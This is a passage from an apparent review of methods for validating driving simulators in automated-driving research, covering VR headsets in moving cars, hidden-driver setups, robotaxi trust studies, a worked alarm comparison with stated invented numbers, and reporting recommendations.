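Being in the real car significantly increased the sense of physical space and naturalness. The headset increased engagement and arousal, but also sickness and workload. For people wearing the headset, the moving car raised the sense of physical space by only 0.14 points, and the average realism rating was slightly lower than in the laboratory. A laboratory could therefore get most of the improvement in these ratings with a headset and no car.

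Higher ratings do not necessarily mean greater validity. If the ordinary car ride is the standard, arousal ratings were most accurate with the three monitors, where they were 0.6 points too low. With the headset, they were 0.7 points too high in the car and 1.1 points too high in the laboratory. Novelty may explain some of this excitement, since 18 of the 28 participants had used virtual reality no more than twice. The laboratory seat vibrated, but participants said they had felt neither the speed humps nor the car accelerating.

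Zou and colleagues conclude that virtual reality in a moving car is an effective alternative to conventional simulators. Their results show that people find it realistic, but not that they react as they would in an automated car. Participants sat in the passenger seat and couldn't take over, because a steering wheel there would have covered the airbag. The drive was uneventful, and the researchers excluded people with a history of motion sickness. Participants could also hear real cars and rain that the headset didn't show.

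Bu and colleagues kept the real street in view and used a headset to add virtual pedestrians to it. Thirty-two people rode in the passenger seat on the same trip around part of Roosevelt Island in New York, once in a real car and once in a fixed-base simulator with a Fiat 500 cab and three projector screens. At some pedestrian crossings, the car stopped and waited for them to press "Proceed" on a phone when they thought it was safe.

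Average trust was 3.71 out of 5 on the road and 3.52 in the cab, and anxiety was low in both. Bu and colleagues analysed these ratings with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For both trust and anxiety, the data were about three times as likely if the settings did not differ as if they did. This is more informative than a non-significant difference, but it doesn't show that any gap is below a chosen margin. However, people felt safer in the cab (4.58) than on the road (4.16).

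Their decisions were less consistent. Fifteen people waited correctly at every crossing in both settings, but 14 made different decisions in their second session. At the first staged crossing, 11 people told the car to go while a pedestrian was about to cross, which led to six virtual collisions. One of these people ran over the same pedestrian in both settings. Even in a real car on a real street, some people did not treat virtual pedestrians as they would presumably treat real ones.

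### Hidden drivers, test tracks and robotaxis

Researchers can have participants ride in a car that only appears to drive itself, instead of using a headset. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) describes several versions of this method. The RRADS system used ordinary cars on public roads, with a partition to hide the driver. A later system, Marionette, gave the participant a false steering wheel, and another team hid the driver behind a large screen.

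According to Zou and colleagues, the Marionette wheel signals to the hidden driver what the participant is trying to do. Researchers can time the participant's first movement, but the car responds only after the hidden driver has noticed the signal and copied it, so the method is unsuitable for judging how well people steer after a takeover. The Chalmers team avoided this problem by using a Volvo with a second steering wheel in the back, which left the normal controls to the participant.

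The deception can also fail. In pilot sessions run by Bu and colleagues, the sounds of the pedals and steering wheel revealed the driver, so they told participants that a researcher was driving. One participant later admitted forgetting to pretend that the car was automated when rating trust in it.

Even a perfectly hidden driver drives like a human, and a smooth, experienced one might earn more trust than the software would. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) argues that experiments with hidden drivers cannot faithfully reproduce how real robotaxis drive. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) makes a similar point about experiments on how other drivers respond to automated cars.

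On a test track, a robot can replace the hidden driver. *The real T(h)OR* (2019) used one to operate a car while participants worked on other tasks, then gave them a takeover request and a real obstacle to avoid. A robot can approach the obstacle the same way every time, and a foam obstacle allows an urgent test with little risk of injury. Participants still know they are on a closed track, so they may worry less about swerving into another lane.

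Researchers can now study trust and comfort using automated cars in public service. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people on their first ride in a driverless taxi in Guangzhou, China. The trip covered about 15 km of city roads in 40 minutes. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13).

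*Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reports trust ratings that 30 first-time riders gave every two minutes. Trust fluctuated for 16 riders, rose for 11, fell for one and stayed constant for two. Eleven riders described sudden braking, emergency steering or abrupt lane changes, which a hidden driver would probably try to avoid. The two samples are so similar in age, sex and route that they may be the same people.

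The 2024 paper suggests that simulators may not fully reveal people's attitudes to high-risk systems. That is plausible, but the study had no simulator group for comparison. The researchers could test the idea by showing other people the same trip at a desk and asking them for a rating every two minutes.

Two experimenters sat in the car during these taxi rides, and the 2025 paper reports that participants could not use their phones, so the rides could not show how people behave alone. Robotaxi passengers also cannot take over the driving, so these rides can't validate takeover times. Most volunteers will still be new to riding in a driverless car. In the United States, only 5% of adults said they had done so (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

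### A worked comparison of two alarms

Suppose a carmaker wants to choose between a beep and a spoken warning for takeovers on straight motorways. It can compare them cheaply on a desktop simulator, then check the result in a real car. The results and sample sizes in this example are invented.

The team tests 48 people at a desk with a first-person camera and a force-feedback wheel. After practising braking and lane changes, each person takes two 20-minute automated drives at 80 km/h. Each drive has one alarm, which comes seven seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. Half the participants hear the beep first. Takeover time ends when the driver turns the wheel by 2° or presses the brake by 10%.

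Both alarms are tested with the same obstacle and traffic. In one experiment in *Your Interface, Your Control*, the two types of display appeared in different critical situations, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced the results.

On average, people respond 0.6 seconds faster to the beep. After the team adjusts for people being quicker the second time, the difference between each person's two times has a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. The 95% confidence interval for the beep's advantage runs from about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

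Before going to the track, the team decides that an advantage of less than 0.2 seconds, or about 4 metres at 80 km/h, is too small to matter. It also writes down how it will interpret each possible result. It then tests 24 new people in a car driven by a robot, with a foam obstacle and the same speed, warning time and order of events as at the desk. If the times vary as much as they did there, the 90% confidence interval will extend about 0.28 seconds either side of the average.

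| Beep's advantage on the track | 90% interval | What it means for the desktop finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0.32 to 0.88 s | Supported, because the whole interval is above 0.2 |
| 0.3 s | 0.02 to 0.58 s | Undecided, because the advantage may be too small to matter |
| −0.1 s | −0.38 to 0.18 s | Undone, because any advantage is too small to matter |
| −0.5 s | −0.78 to −0.22 s | Reversed, because the spoken warning is usefully faster |

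If the beep's true advantage on the track is 0.6 seconds, this study has roughly a three-in-four chance of supporting the desktop finding. An undecided result would therefore be a reason to test more people, not evidence against the simulator.

The team also needs a rule for missed alarms. Tyre and wind noise might drown out a beep that everybody hears in a quiet laboratory. If people on the track miss the beep more often than the spoken warning, the team should reconsider using the beep, even if those who hear it respond faster. The team should also compare steering after the takeover, in case the alarm that produces faster responses leads to worse control.

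A supported finding would justify choosing the beep for straight roads, but it would not establish relative validity, which requires showing that the beep's advantage is about the same size in both settings. With these samples, the 90% interval for the difference between the two advantages extends about 0.34 seconds either side of the estimate, so the team could not show that they match within 0.3 seconds even if the observed averages were identical. The team would need roughly 120 people in each setting for an 80% chance of showing this, if the true advantages are equal. It would also need a separate test in bends, where an alarm's urgency can have the opposite effect.

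Absolute validity would be even harder to achieve, because takeover times also differ between real cars. Liang and colleagues cite a report on 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, in which average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A desktop simulator could match one of these cars and be off by more than two seconds for another.

### What a paper should report

Wynne and colleagues call for better reporting of a simulator's validation evidence, its simulated environment and the full statistical results. They also want researchers to validate their own equipment instead of relying on tests of a similar simulator. For a desktop study of automated driving, readers need at least the following details:

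- The camera's height, its distance from the driver's eye position, its tilt and whether participants could change the view.
- The field of view set in the software, the size of the monitor and the participant's distance from it.
- The delay between moving the controls and seeing the picture change, as well as any delay in the alarm. Bu and colleagues report a display delay of about 35 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels one metre. Wireless headphones can delay a sound by a tenth of a second or more, enough to distort a comparison between a sound and a light.
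- The wheel's model, strongest force and steering ratio, and what it does during automated driving and at the moment of takeover.
- The number of people who started, stopped early or missed an alarm, with their reasons for stopping, their sickness scores and the way the analysis treated them.
- The kind of validity claimed, the measure and situation it covers, the margin and the real car used for comparison. Agreement with a better simulator is not enough. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, 30 experienced drivers used two simulators that largely matched each other, but two simulators can share the same error.
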